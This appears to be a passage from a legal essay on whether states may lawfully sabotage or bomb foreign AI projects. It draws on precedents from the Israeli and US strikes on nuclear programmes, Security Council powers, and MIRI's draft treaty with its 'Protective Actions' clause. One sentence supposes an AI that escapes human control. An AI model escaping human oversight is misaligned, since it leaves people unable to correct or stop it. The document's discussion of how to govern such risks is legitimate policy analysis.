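The muted reaction to Israel's strike on Syria has simpler explanations than a change in states' views since 1981. Israel did not claim a right to strike, so other governments had no claim to reject. Syria, unlike Iraq in 1981, also seems to have had a reason to avoid a loud protest, which would have drawn attention to the building. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Other governments' silence is also poor evidence of acceptance because neither Israel nor Syria would say what had happened, and most governments first heard the details from a third country seven months later.

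Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither has acknowledged it. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that enemies had caused problems with a limited number of centrifuges, but Iran did not report an armed attack to the Security Council. By 2024 no state had called the operation a use of force, as Corn and Jensen noted for the Lieber Institute.

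Governments have not treated Stuxnet as a use of force, although they accept a general rule that seems to cover it. Physical destruction is the easiest case for treating a cyber operation as force. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that cyber activities causing "significant destruction" would probably qualify, but he did not mention Stuxnet. One reason to hold back was that an accuser would have to prove who was responsible. A government with its own sabotage programme might also not want a strict precedent, and if Iran had announced an armed attack, it would have had to decide how to respond.

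These cases show that governments will tolerate damage from a deniable operation when they would probably protest the same damage from an airstrike. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on this tolerance. The cases do not show that governments think sabotage is lawful.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran openly on June 13, 2025, hitting nuclear and missile sites, commanders and scientists, and this time it explained why. Its ambassador sent the Security Council a statement by Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar (Danon, 2025, *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025*). Sa'ar called the operation a last resort and "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". He said Iran had secretly accelerated its weapons work and pointed out that the IAEA's governing board had just found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. He also listed Iran's missile barrages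 of 2024 and attacks by armed groups it supports, and described an "ongoing armed conflict". Israel could now also cite a broken treaty duty and earlier attacks, whereas in 1981 it had relied on the danger of the reactor itself.

The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025*, it claimed collective self-defence, which means helping another state, in this case Israel, to defend itself. It did not say that an Iranian attack was imminent, but cited more than four decades of Iranian hostility and the danger that Iran would obtain and use a nuclear weapon. It also said that the strike had advanced "vital United States interests", which, like the American explanations in the Nicaragua case, was a statement of policy and not a claim of a legal right.

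The facts were also disputed. The US director of national intelligence had testified in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and the IAEA had found no proof of a systematic effort to build one, according to the Center for International Policy. According to D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, international lawyers disagreed about whether Israel faced a last chance to act.

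Iran's ambassador called Israel's attack aggression on the day it began (Iravani, 2025, *Letter dated 13 June 2025*). Iran later cited Resolution 487 in its complaint to the Secretary-General, as The New Region's *Iran urges UN to 'condemn' Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025) reported. Russia, China, Japan, Iraq, Oman and Saudi Arabia all denounced the attack, according to *Asian Leaders Condemn Israeli Strikes on Iran*, published on an anti-war website. When the United States joined in within ten days, Russia called its strikes a gross violation of international law. Saudi Arabia reacted more mildly to the United States, the more powerful attacker, than it had to Israel. It expressed "deep concern" but did not directly condemn the US strikes, according to SigmaLive's *International reaction to US strikes on Iran varies sharply*.

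Western governments mostly avoided the legal question. G7 leaders affirmed that Israel had a right to defend itself. Britain told the Council that Iran's nuclear programme was a serious threat, that the United States had acted to "alleviate that threat", and that British forces had not taken part. Rebecca Hamilton, who quotes this statement in Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), observes that Britain carefully avoided calling the strikes unlawful. In 1981, Britain's ambassador had told the same Council that Israel's raid had no place in international law.

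A post from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out that the attackers and the critics of the strikes both treated international law as the standard for any use of force between states.

The strikes also damaged the inspection system, as the Council had feared in 1981. On June 25, Iran's parliament passed a bill to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A country that expects to be bombed even if it cooperates has little reason to let inspectors in, and the same would presumably be true of AI inspections.

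### The attack of February 2026

The second campaign went much further. On February 28, 2026, during preparations for more nuclear talks, the United States and Israel struck about twenty Iranian cities and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Security Council met the same day. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, called Iran's missile and nuclear ambitions "a grave and mounting danger", according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*. Agence France-Presse's *US, Israel defend strikes at UN as Iran alleges 'war crime'* (2026) reports that he also told the Council that the international community had long affirmed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon. His argument came close to claiming that states may enforce non-proliferation by bombing.

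The United States did not make that claim in its formal justification. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* invoked US and Israeli self-defence and called the attack "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict". Lewis and Zengerle's *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran’s ‘aggression’ over decades* (2026) reported that Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the same position in April. *Laws of war* (2026) quotes his view that a state in an ongoing conflict need not keep reassessing whether its resort to force is necessary and proportionate.

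The argument's weakness is that the fighting had stopped. Finucane points out in Just Security that the US defense secretary had announced a ceasefire and "the end of the 12-day war" in June 2025. D'Alessandra quotes the Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, who add that the 2025 strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme, so the threat was less imminent than before. D'Alessandra herself considers the claim of a continuing American-Iranian conflict plainly wrong factually.

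If other states accepted the ongoing-conflict argument, it would be more dangerous than the 2002 doctrine, because two countries that had once exchanged fire could attack each other years later without showing that an attack was imminent. The argument would not help a state that wanted to strike the AI project of a country it had never fought, though this limit is an inference from the argument itself.

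Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said that the United States had struck first because Israel was going to attack in any case and Iran would then retaliate against American forces. He later retracted this. The law professor Eliav Lieblich replied that a state involved in the first attack cannot claim self-defence against the response to it, and that a state with influence over its ally must first try to dissuade that ally from attacking. By the same reasoning, a government could not join an ally's raid on a foreign data centre merely because it expected retaliation.

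Most of the fifteen members of the UN Security Council did not explicitly condemn the United States and Israel for attacking Iran, according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026). Pakistan condemned the attack, Russia called it aggression and China condemned the use of force. Colombia's delegate said that no state may claim a right to attack another to change its regime. Bahrain, speaking for the Gulf states, condemned Iran, which had responded by firing on American bases and other targets in their territory.

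America's allies split over the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Canada and Australia supported the United States in acting to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Manila Bulletin's *UN chief condemns US-Israeli attacks on Iran during emergency Security Council meeting* (2026) reported that Britain, France and Germany said they had not taken part, and that their leaders condemned only Iran's strikes. Spain criticised the American and Israeli strikes directly, The Republic reported. On March 11, the UN Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours in Resolution 2817. *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the number of co-sponsors as 136.

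Legal opinion was much more one-sided. More than a hundred international law experts signed a letter in April warning that the American strikes violated the Charter. A few lawyers disagreed, including Rosa Freedman, a law professor at the University of Reading, who told DW that the strikes were "completely lawful" in view of Iran's record and the purpose of the United Nations.

### Whether the ban has loosened

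Davit Khachatryan, writing for the Center for International Policy, argues that the American operations in Venezuela and Iran are creating "a new operational norm" under which the strongest state decides alone when to use force. He thinks Western governments are helping to legitimize the theory that a state may attack because it expects another state to develop a dangerous capability. That theory has no obvious limit, and he warns that China, Russia, India and regional powers are watching. If he is right, the theory would easily cover AI, since nearly every fear about AI concerns a capability that somebody may develop.

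Israel's 1981 attack was condemned and the 2026 attack was not, but this supports him less than it seems to. Israel had no veto in 1981, and the United States voted to condemn it. In 2025 and 2026, the United States was one of the attackers and could have vetoed any resolution against itself.

Individual governments' statements are therefore better evidence, but many are ambiguous. PBS's *World reacts as U.S.-Israeli attacks on Iran sprawl into regional war* suggests that countries which kept quiet about the first strikes may have done so because of President Trump. Hamilton mentions his tariffs and threats, and Europe's dependence on American arms while Russia is at war nearby. A government that says nothing because it fears tariffs has not accepted a legal claim. Canada and Australia backed the aim of stopping an Iranian bomb, but even they did not assert that states in general may bomb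 nuclear programmes.

The attackers did not assert that either. They relied on self-defence and an existing war. Under the International Court of Justice's 1986 test, a state that defends its conduct by appealing to an existing exception does not weaken the rule, even if its argument is bad. Resolution 2817 also shows that governments still invoke the ban on force. Within two weeks of the attack, 136 of them had sponsored the resolution, which condemned Iran for attacking its neighbours. If the Gulf states had not joined the war, the sponsors had a principled reason to condemn Iran and not the United States, but condemning Iran was also much safer.

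Shany and Cohen think something deeper has changed. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, they describe a "momentous gap" between lawyers, who broadly agree the attack on Iran was illegal, and the many states that reacted mildly or approved. They discuss two explanations: governments may see some illegal force as legitimate, or they may be falling back on a law of self-preservation. In Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton reject both framings and call the attack aggression.

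The evidence suggests that the legal rule against preventive force has survived but the political norm has weakened. The legal rule has survived because hardly any government has claimed that such force is lawful, and many have protested against it. The political norm has weakened because a powerful state can now use preventive force against an unpopular target and lose little support from friendly governments. A government that bombed an AI project might also keep most of that support, depending on its power and the target's reputation, but it would still have no legal right to cite.

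### Two attempts to build a norm openly

States have also tried to create permissive norms by writing rules in advance. Two attempts date from the years around the Iraq war.

The Proliferation Security Initiative grew out of the *So San* incident. In December 2002, the Spanish navy stopped the ship, which was carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the United States found no legal ground for keeping the missiles and let them go. President George W. Bush announced the initiative the following May. Eleven governments then published principles for intercepting weapons of mass destruction and related materials in transit, and promised to follow national and international law in doing so. More than a hundred states have since endorsed the principles.

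Participants in the initiative use powers they already have, such as searching ships in their own ports or ships that fly their own flag. The initiative created no new right to board foreign ships on the high seas. For other ships, the United States signed agreements with countries that register large merchant fleets, including Liberia and Panama. Under the Liberian agreement, the US asks for permission to board a suspect ship and may assume consent if it gets no answer within two hours. In October 2003, the German owner of the *BBC China* agreed to divert the ship to Italy, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. China and India have stayed out, partly because they doubt the initiative's legality, but their absence does not stop participants from using their own powers.

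After NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Security Council's approval, many governments wanted a principled way to stop mass killing. At a UN summit in 2005, they endorsed the responsibility to protect, agreeing that every state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state manifestly failed to do so, the others were prepared to act together through the Council. D'Alessandra reports that most states and experts still think force without the target's consent requires the Council's authorisation. Britain claimed in 2018 that a state may sometimes use force without that authorisation to relieve extreme suffering, but she calls that position an outlier.

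The main test of the responsibility to protect came in Libya in 2011. The Security Council authorised all necessary measures to protect civilians by ten votes to none, with Russia, China, India, Brazil and Germany abstaining. NATO kept bombing until Muammar Gaddafi's government fell. Russia and China said that NATO had turned a mandate to protect civilians into one for regime change, and that October they vetoed a resolution on Syria. The Council has not authorised such force against a government since. The political commitment survived, and in 2021 the General Assembly voted 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to discuss the responsibility to protect every year.

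The Proliferation Security Initiative spread because its members took on few obligations. They gave up sovereignty only by consent, and each could decide case by case whether to help. Supporters of the responsibility to protect needed Russia and China to trust that states would not go beyond the text of an authorisation, and the two countries lost that trust after the intervention in Libya.

No government has yet applied the lessons of these two cases to AI. A coalition could build a similar network to intercept smuggled chips, because chips travel by ship and aircraft through ports that states control. Its members would first need to agree on which shipments were illicit, since most advanced chips are ordinary commercial goods. The network would not affect chips already installed in a data centre. Shutting those down without the host country's consent would require something closer to the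 Libyan mandate, and the coalition would probably never get another mandate if it used the first to cripple a rival's whole AI industry.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

A possible attack on an AI project differs from the nuclear cases, mostly in ways that would make it harder to justify. Iraq, Syria and Iran had all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. Iran's breach of its treaty obligations did not make force lawful, but Israel could cite it in 2025, and it gave friendly states a reason to sympathise. No general treaty forbids countries from training very powerful AI systems. A government that trained one would be in roughly the same position as Iraq in 1981, when the UN Security Council could point out that Iraq had kept its commitments.

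The IAEA also gave other governments information that did not come from the attacker. Its inspectors vouched for Iraq's compliance with nuclear safeguards in 1981, later concluded that Syria had very likely built a secret reactor, and reported on Iran for decades. AI has no such inspectorate, so after a strike on a data centre, other governments would have to choose between the attacker's intelligence and the developer's account. Many would be slow to believe the attacker because the intelligence used to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq was wrong.

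Governments ran the programmes at Osirak and Natanz, while private companies run most leading AI projects, often with foreign investors and customers. The computers that train a model may serve hospitals or banks at other times. An attack could therefore harm people and firms in many countries, and each of those countries would have a reason to protest. The attacker would also find it harder to argue that it was responding to a hostile government policy, since the government might have done no more than allow the project.

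A state that attacked a dangerous AI project could win wider support than one that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, if other governments believed in the danger. An Iranian bomb would have threatened Israel and Iran's other neighbours most directly, while an AI that escaped human control might threaten everyone, so more governments would have a stake in stopping it.

The largest difference between these cases and an attack on a leading AI project is that Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked, so their enemies could bomb them without risking a nuclear reply. The most advanced AI projects are in the United States and China, both of which have nuclear weapons. Governments' statements and silence about Osirak and Natanz don't show how they would react if one nuclear power bombed a laboratory in another. The cases are a better guide to an attack on a data centre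 in a smaller country without nuclear weapons. The attacker would run less risk there, but the leading project is unlikely to be in such a country.

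## Authorisation by the Security Council or by treaty

Permission from the Security Council would have made the attacks on Osirak, al-Kibar and Iran's nuclear sites lawful, but the states that bombed them did not have it. A government that wanted to stop a foreign AI project could ask the Council for permission or make a treaty with other governments that grants permission in advance. The Council has used its powers against weapons programmes several times but not yet against an AI project, and no such treaty is in force. Conclusions about how either route would work for AI are therefore inferences from general law.

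### From Article 39 to Article 42

The Council's coercive powers come from Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. Before the Council can take enforcement measures, it must decide under Article 39 whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists, according to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace*. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council has wide freedom to decide what counts. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to the peace, although nobody had caused the outbreak deliberately. It could presumably do the same for an AI system that was slipping out of its developers' control, so Article 39 suits that risk much better than the law of self-defence does.

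Before deciding on stronger measures, the Council can use Article 40 to call for provisional measures that leave the parties' rights unchanged. It might ask a government to suspend a training run for two months while inspectors examine it. Article 41 covers measures short of force, including a complete or partial interruption of trade and communications. That would allow an embargo on chips and probably a ban on renting computing power to the target. Under Article 42, the Council may take military action if it considers that Article 41 measures have failed or "would be inadequate". It does not have to try sanctions first, which could matter if a training run was due to finish in weeks.

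The Charter's drafters expected members to place forces at the Council's disposal, but no state has signed the necessary agreement. The Council instead authorises willing states to use force, as it did after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

A Council decision has legal effects that no group of allies can produce. Article 25 of the UN Charter requires every member to carry it out. Article 2(7) normally keeps the UN out of a country's domestic affairs, but it exempts enforcement under Chapter VII, so a country hosting an AI project could not object that its technology policy was a domestic matter. Under Article 103, members' duties under the Charter prevail over their duties under other agreements. In 1992 the International Court of Justice applied this rule provisionally, finding that Libya's duty to obey a Council resolution prevailed over the rights it claimed under an aviation treaty. By the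 same reasoning, a government that stopped chip sales to a country on the Council's orders would not have to rely on the World Trade Organization's security exception.

### The disarmament of Iraq

The most intrusive model is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which set the terms of the ceasefire after a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had to let international inspectors destroy, remove or disable its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, along with the laboratories and factories that supported them. It had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. A special commission would then inspect those sites and any others it chose. The IAEA would take control of all nuclear material that Iraq could use in weapons. Iraq also had to accept long-term monitoring, and the ban on its exports would end only after the Council agreed that Iraq had completed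 the disarmament steps. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained.

Much of this would carry over to AI. A resolution could order a country to declare its chip clusters, admit inspectors to undeclared sites and give up some of its hardware. It could also cover research, since Resolution 687 did. The circumstances are much harder to reproduce. Iraq had invaded a neighbour and lost a war, and the formal ceasefire would begin only when it notified the UN that it accepted the terms. A country that hosts a feared AI project will probably not have invaded a neighbour or lost a war, so it would have far less reason to accept such terms.

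Resolution 687 also left a dispute about who could enforce it. In the final paragraph, the Council itself undertook to take "such further steps as may be required". When inspections broke down in 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq without a new resolution. They cited Iraq's breach of earlier resolutions, but Russia and China objected. The same dispute arose in 2003. A resolution on AI would need to specify who may use force and who decides whether the target has complied. Russia and China would be unlikely to accept vaguer terms after the intervention in Libya.

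### Resolution 1540 and private developers

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* finds that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens peace, and on that basis imposes duties on all states. They must refuse to help non-state actors obtain such weapons, and must pass and enforce laws that bar those actors from obtaining them. They must also secure the relevant materials and control exports and their financing.

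The resolution passed unanimously. According to Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), it bound all UN members, did not authorise force and took less time than a treaty usually does. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament organisation, says that the resolution's first three paragraphs create enforceable legal duties, while the rest have only political weight.

Resolution 1540 is a promising model because private companies do most leading AI work. A similar resolution could order every government to license large training runs, track advanced chips and punish anyone who supplied an unlicensed developer. It would also help to fill the gap in the law of countermeasures, because a government that let its companies ignore the rules would be breaching a definite duty. Other states would no longer have to derive that duty from due diligence or the precautionary principle.

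Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so it doesn't cover governments' own weapons programmes. If an AI resolution had the same gap, a government could take over a company's forbidden project and continue it. Drafters could easily close this gap, but the United States and China would then be voting to restrict their own governments.

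The way the Council made Resolution 1540 also caused resentment. Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540* reports that the five permanent members discussed an American draft among themselves for months before bringing in the ten elected members. The Acronym Institute found that some distrust remained even after revisions met many of the objections, perhaps more because of the process than the result. An AI rule that five nuclear powers drafted in private would probably meet more resistance, since many more countries want advanced AI than want nerve gas.

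### Iran and the reversed veto

Between 2006 and 2010 the Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed several rounds of sanctions. It lifted them under Resolution 2231 of 2015, which endorsed a nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries. Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto any later attempt to restore the sanctions, so the negotiators agreed that if a participant in the deal reported a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. This mechanism, known as snapback, "cannot be blocked", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

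France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback on August 28, 2025. Iran's foreign minister offered inspectors limited access to enrichment sites, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. The Europeans wanted full access, an account of about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and direct talks between Iran and the United States. Russia and China made a last attempt to postpone the sanctions for six months, but it won only four votes, as Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported. Algeria and Pakistan were the only other members to support it. Nine members voted against the delay and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. The sanctions returned the day after the vote, along with the old ban on enrichment.

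Russia refused to accept the result. Its deputy ambassador told the Council that "there has been no snapback" and called moves to revive the earlier resolutions null and void (RFE/RL, 2025). Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and broken their own commitments (UN News, 2025). The mechanism worked as designed inside the Council, but it could not make a permanent member treat the sanctions as binding. Iran responded by moving to suspend its latest arrangement with the IAEA, so the sanctions also somewhat weakened inspection.

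Snapback would suit an AI agreement between governments that trust each other today but expect disputes later. The Council could adopt a chip embargo in advance and suspend it for as long as a country stayed below a training limit. After a reported breach, the embargo would take effect unless the Council voted to stop it. Negotiators would have to decide carefully who could report a breach. In 2020, most Council members rejected a US attempt to trigger snapback against Iran because the United States had left the nuclear deal two years earlier.

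### When the leading AI states hold vetoes

A Council decision on enforcement needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. Article 27 requires a member that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but this rule does not cover Chapter VII. The United States and China could therefore each vote on whether an AI project in their own country threatened the peace. Those two countries host the most advanced projects, so the Council can act against the most likely sources of danger only if the host government agrees. Any permanent member could also veto action against a friendly country's project. The General Assembly could debate the matter and recommend measures, but its recommendations would not be binding.

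The veto is part of a wider pattern of great powers avoiding constraints. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that IAEA-style monitoring applies largely to regional powers and that great powers have not submitted to anything similarly invasive. They also find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. AI may make inspection harder still when it overlaps with cyber weapons, because a digital weapon, unlike explosives, loses much of its value once inspectors have listed it.

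In their view, the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent is to stop a technology from spreading to new states and to set norms for its use. The Council's record fits that view, since it has disarmed or sanctioned Iraq, Iran and North Korea while its permanent members kept their own arsenals. A similar policy on AI would be useful against a reckless developer in a smaller country, but it would do nothing about the projects in California and Hangzhou that worry many proponents of coercion.

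But most of these obstacles would shrink if the American and Chinese governments both became convinced of the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement starts from that assumption.

### The draft agreement's council and limits

Scher and colleagues give most of the power in their draft to an Executive Council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree on any new decision, and either could veto the work of a technical body that ran the system from day to day. Besides the cap of 10^24 operations on new training runs, the draft would limit further training of an existing model to 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would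 have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues describe the numbers as guesses that need further study. They expect there will be pressure to lower the limits over time, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year.

### Article XII clause by clause

Article XII sets out when a party could take Protective Actions. To justify these actions legally, the parties would first recognise that superintelligence anywhere threatens all of them, that Article 51 of the Charter gives states a right of self-defence, and that the speed of the threat may require them to act pre-emptively.

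Under the draft agreement, a party could act on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, was conducting forbidden work or "imminently intends" to do so. This threshold is low because imminence refers to the work rather than the harm. A training run due to start next week would qualify even if nobody knew when, or whether, the finished system might hurt anyone. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so the accuser would have to show only that the run was too large. The draft does not define "credible evidence", and Article XII does not require prior approval, so each party would judge the evidence for itself.

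Protective Actions are supposed to be a last resort, and parties should first try other approaches, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. But this does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a government that feared a training run would nearly always regard it as time-sensitive. The appeal is also only one of several examples, so a party could impose sanctions and then attack without appealing to the Council.

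Under the draft, any action must be necessary and proportionate to prevent the forbidden activity. The wording resembles the law of self-defence, but self-defence presupposes an attack. A party could bomb a data centre that had harmed nobody and still meet the draft's test, if no milder measure would have stopped the training run.

The permitted measures include cyber sabotage, seizing large clusters of chips, military action against AI hardware and disabling particular facilities. These examples all concern equipment and sites, not researchers, although the word "include" leaves the list open. Parties must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This is weaker than the law of armed conflict, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, whatever the mission requires. The stricter rule would still apply to any party that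 used military force.

Article XII also limits the aims of a Protective Action. A party may not use one as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing wider military aims, and it may not occupy land permanently. This addresses the complaint Russia and China made about Libya, at least on paper.

The acting party must publish a statement when it begins the action, or as soon as security allows. In it, the party must explain its purpose, name the activities and assets it is targeting, state what would end the action and promise to stop once that happens. A government would find it hard to comply and still deny an act of sabotage. The statement may come after the attack, so it does not guarantee a warning.

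The action must end if the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, if inspectors verify that the target has surrendered or destroyed its chips, or if the acting party decides that the threat has passed. Certification could be a problem if the attacker is the United States or China, since either can veto the technical body's decisions.

The other parties promise not to retaliate against a "measured" action, impose sanctions over it, or treat it as a provocation or as aggression. This promise would be valuable between the United States and China, since each might fear most that the other would misread its strike on a third country. A target outside the agreement would not be bound by the promise or reassured by it.

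Finally, the Executive Council reviews every action. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose extra monitoring on the offender, take away AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend Protective Actions against the offender. Such a finding would presumably need consensus, so the United States could block a finding against itself, as it can in the Security Council. Another version of the text, Article XII in *If Anyone Builds It*, would also require the Executive Council to report to a conference of all the parties, which would at least expose a powerful member to criticism. Under Article XI, any party can complain about a misused Protective Action, and the accused must explain itself within five days.

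### What members could agree to in advance

The draft has its strongest legal basis for measures against its own members. A state can consent by treaty to acts that would otherwise violate its rights. Members could agree to let inspectors into data centres, surrender chips after a breach and allow others to cut off trade with them. They could probably also accept some interference with their computers, if the treaty described it precisely.

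Consent to future force is more doubtful, and lawyers disagree about whether a treaty can authorise force against a government that objects at the time. The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved 5,000 troops for Burundi, where political killings were spreading. Burundi's president said that his country would fight them, and the Union's leaders dropped the plan a month later. The case for authorising force by treaty is strongest if a joint body decides when to use it, as the African Union's treaty requires, whereas Article XII lets any single member decide.

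Article XV of the draft lets a member withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that year it must remove or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It would remain exposed to Protective Actions after leaving. The dismantling requirement is defensible, because obligations that fall due before a state leaves are normally enforceable. Continued exposure to attack is harder to defend, because the consent that justified it would have ended.

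### Outsiders, the Charter and void treaties

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides that a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that has not consented to it. A non-member therefore cannot violate the agreement's training limits, although Article XII of the agreement treats it as though it could. Members may still refuse to sell a non-member chips or to buy its AI services, but they cannot authorise one another to break into its computers or bomb its buildings.

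Pressing outsiders to join might not solve this. Under Article 52 of the Convention, a treaty is void if a state concluded it because of an unlawful threat of force. A government that signed after the coalition threatened to bomb its data centres could later say it had never validly agreed. The Convention has no equivalent rule for economic pressure, which is a good reason to use trade measures instead.

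Article 103 of the Charter also limits what a treaty could authorise, because members' obligations under the Charter prevail over their obligations under other treaties. If a smaller member of the coalition struck a neighbour's data centre and the Security Council ordered sanctions against the attacker, the other members would have to carry out the Council's decision, even though they had promised under Article XII not to punish a measured Protective Action. The Charter's ban on force prevails in the same way, so an agreement between the United States and China could not release either of them from its duty not to use force against a third country.

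Article 103 of the UN Charter overrides only the conflicting obligation. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention voids the whole treaty if it conflicted with a peremptory norm when states concluded it. The ban on aggression is such a norm, and an unprovoked air strike on a country outside the agreement could well be aggression. Article 44 of the Convention doesn't allow the offending clause to be removed to save the rest, so if Article XII breached the ban, the chip tracking, inspections and training limits would also be void.

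A lawyer defending the draft could argue that Article XII, which refers to the Charter and to necessary and proportionate action, lets parties use force only when the existing law of self-defence allows it. Courts prefer interpretations that keep a treaty consistent with peremptory norms, and this one would probably keep the agreement from being void. But the article would then authorise hardly any new use of force, and the threat to bomb a rogue data centre would usually have no legal basis.

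Scher and colleagues' appeal to self-defence does not solve the problem. Training a model is not an armed attack, and states cannot make it one by calling their response defensive. A treaty's interpretation of the UN Charter binds all the Charter's members only if all of them accept it. A country outside a coalition would therefore keep its full protection under Article 2(4), whatever the coalition's members agreed about Article 51.

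A court may never rule on these questions. The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention, though it treats many of the convention's rules as customary law, and China rejects the clause that sends disputes over Article 53 to the International Court of Justice. The legal defects would still matter, because allies might refuse to let their bases be used and legislatures might hesitate to ratify an agreement that their own lawyers considered void.

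### The use of precedent

Scher and colleagues give precedents for every article of their draft. They say the precedents show that similar arrangements are feasible but do not prove that such arrangements would work. For Article XII, they cite UN sanctions on Iran, the disarmament commission in Iraq, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, Stuxnet and the June 2025 strikes on Iran.

The Security Council ordered the sanctions and created the commission. It authorised neither Stuxnet nor the 2025 strikes, and the 1998 bombing rested on a disputed reading of earlier resolutions. These cases support the claim that powerful states sometimes act against dangerous technology, but not that a treaty can give them the right to do so. Resolution 1718, the draft's precedent for pursuing states that withdraw, has the same problem. The Council adopted it against North Korea in 2006, after the country had left the Non-Proliferation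 Treaty and tested a bomb. North Korea had to comply because it was still a UN member, and no group of treaty parties could have imposed the same duty on it.

Scher and colleagues at the MIRI Technical Governance Team call North Korea and Iran good examples of how to deal with countries that defy such norms. North Korea is an odd choice because, as they acknowledge, it built its weapons despite the sanctions. They also insist that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. By that standard, a policy that held back every country but one would have failed completely.

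Scher and colleagues recognise that their agreement could leave Protective Actions unmentioned, as comparable agreements often do. They prefer to spell them out because they think clear threats deter better and written conditions make abuse harder. Both reasons are sensible, but the explicit text creates the legal risk to the rest of the agreement. Putting Protective Actions in a separate instrument would at least preserve the inspections and training limits if the authorisation turned out to be void.

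They concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They therefore sketch a gradual path that begins with a joint declaration against AI cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. The two governments would later exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate binding limits only in the third stage, so they might cooperate usefully for several years before having to agree on the use of force.

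### Designs that are easier to defend

Inspection by consent raises few legal objections. Under the draft's Article X, a member would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, so the United States and China could each refuse an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council votes to stop it. But no member has ever requested one, which suggests that governments find it politically damaging to accuse each other so openly.

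Members can agree in advance to lose a treaty's benefits if they violate it, and this penalty requires no force. The MIRI team proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and helping poorer members with the costs. Outsiders would lose access to chips and to the members' markets for AI services. Losing access to chips is a serious threat because three companies dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Taiwanese and Dutch companies have near-monopolies in chipmaking. Existing chips also wear out and become obsolete, but that takes years, and a country with a large stock could finish a dangerous project in the meantime.

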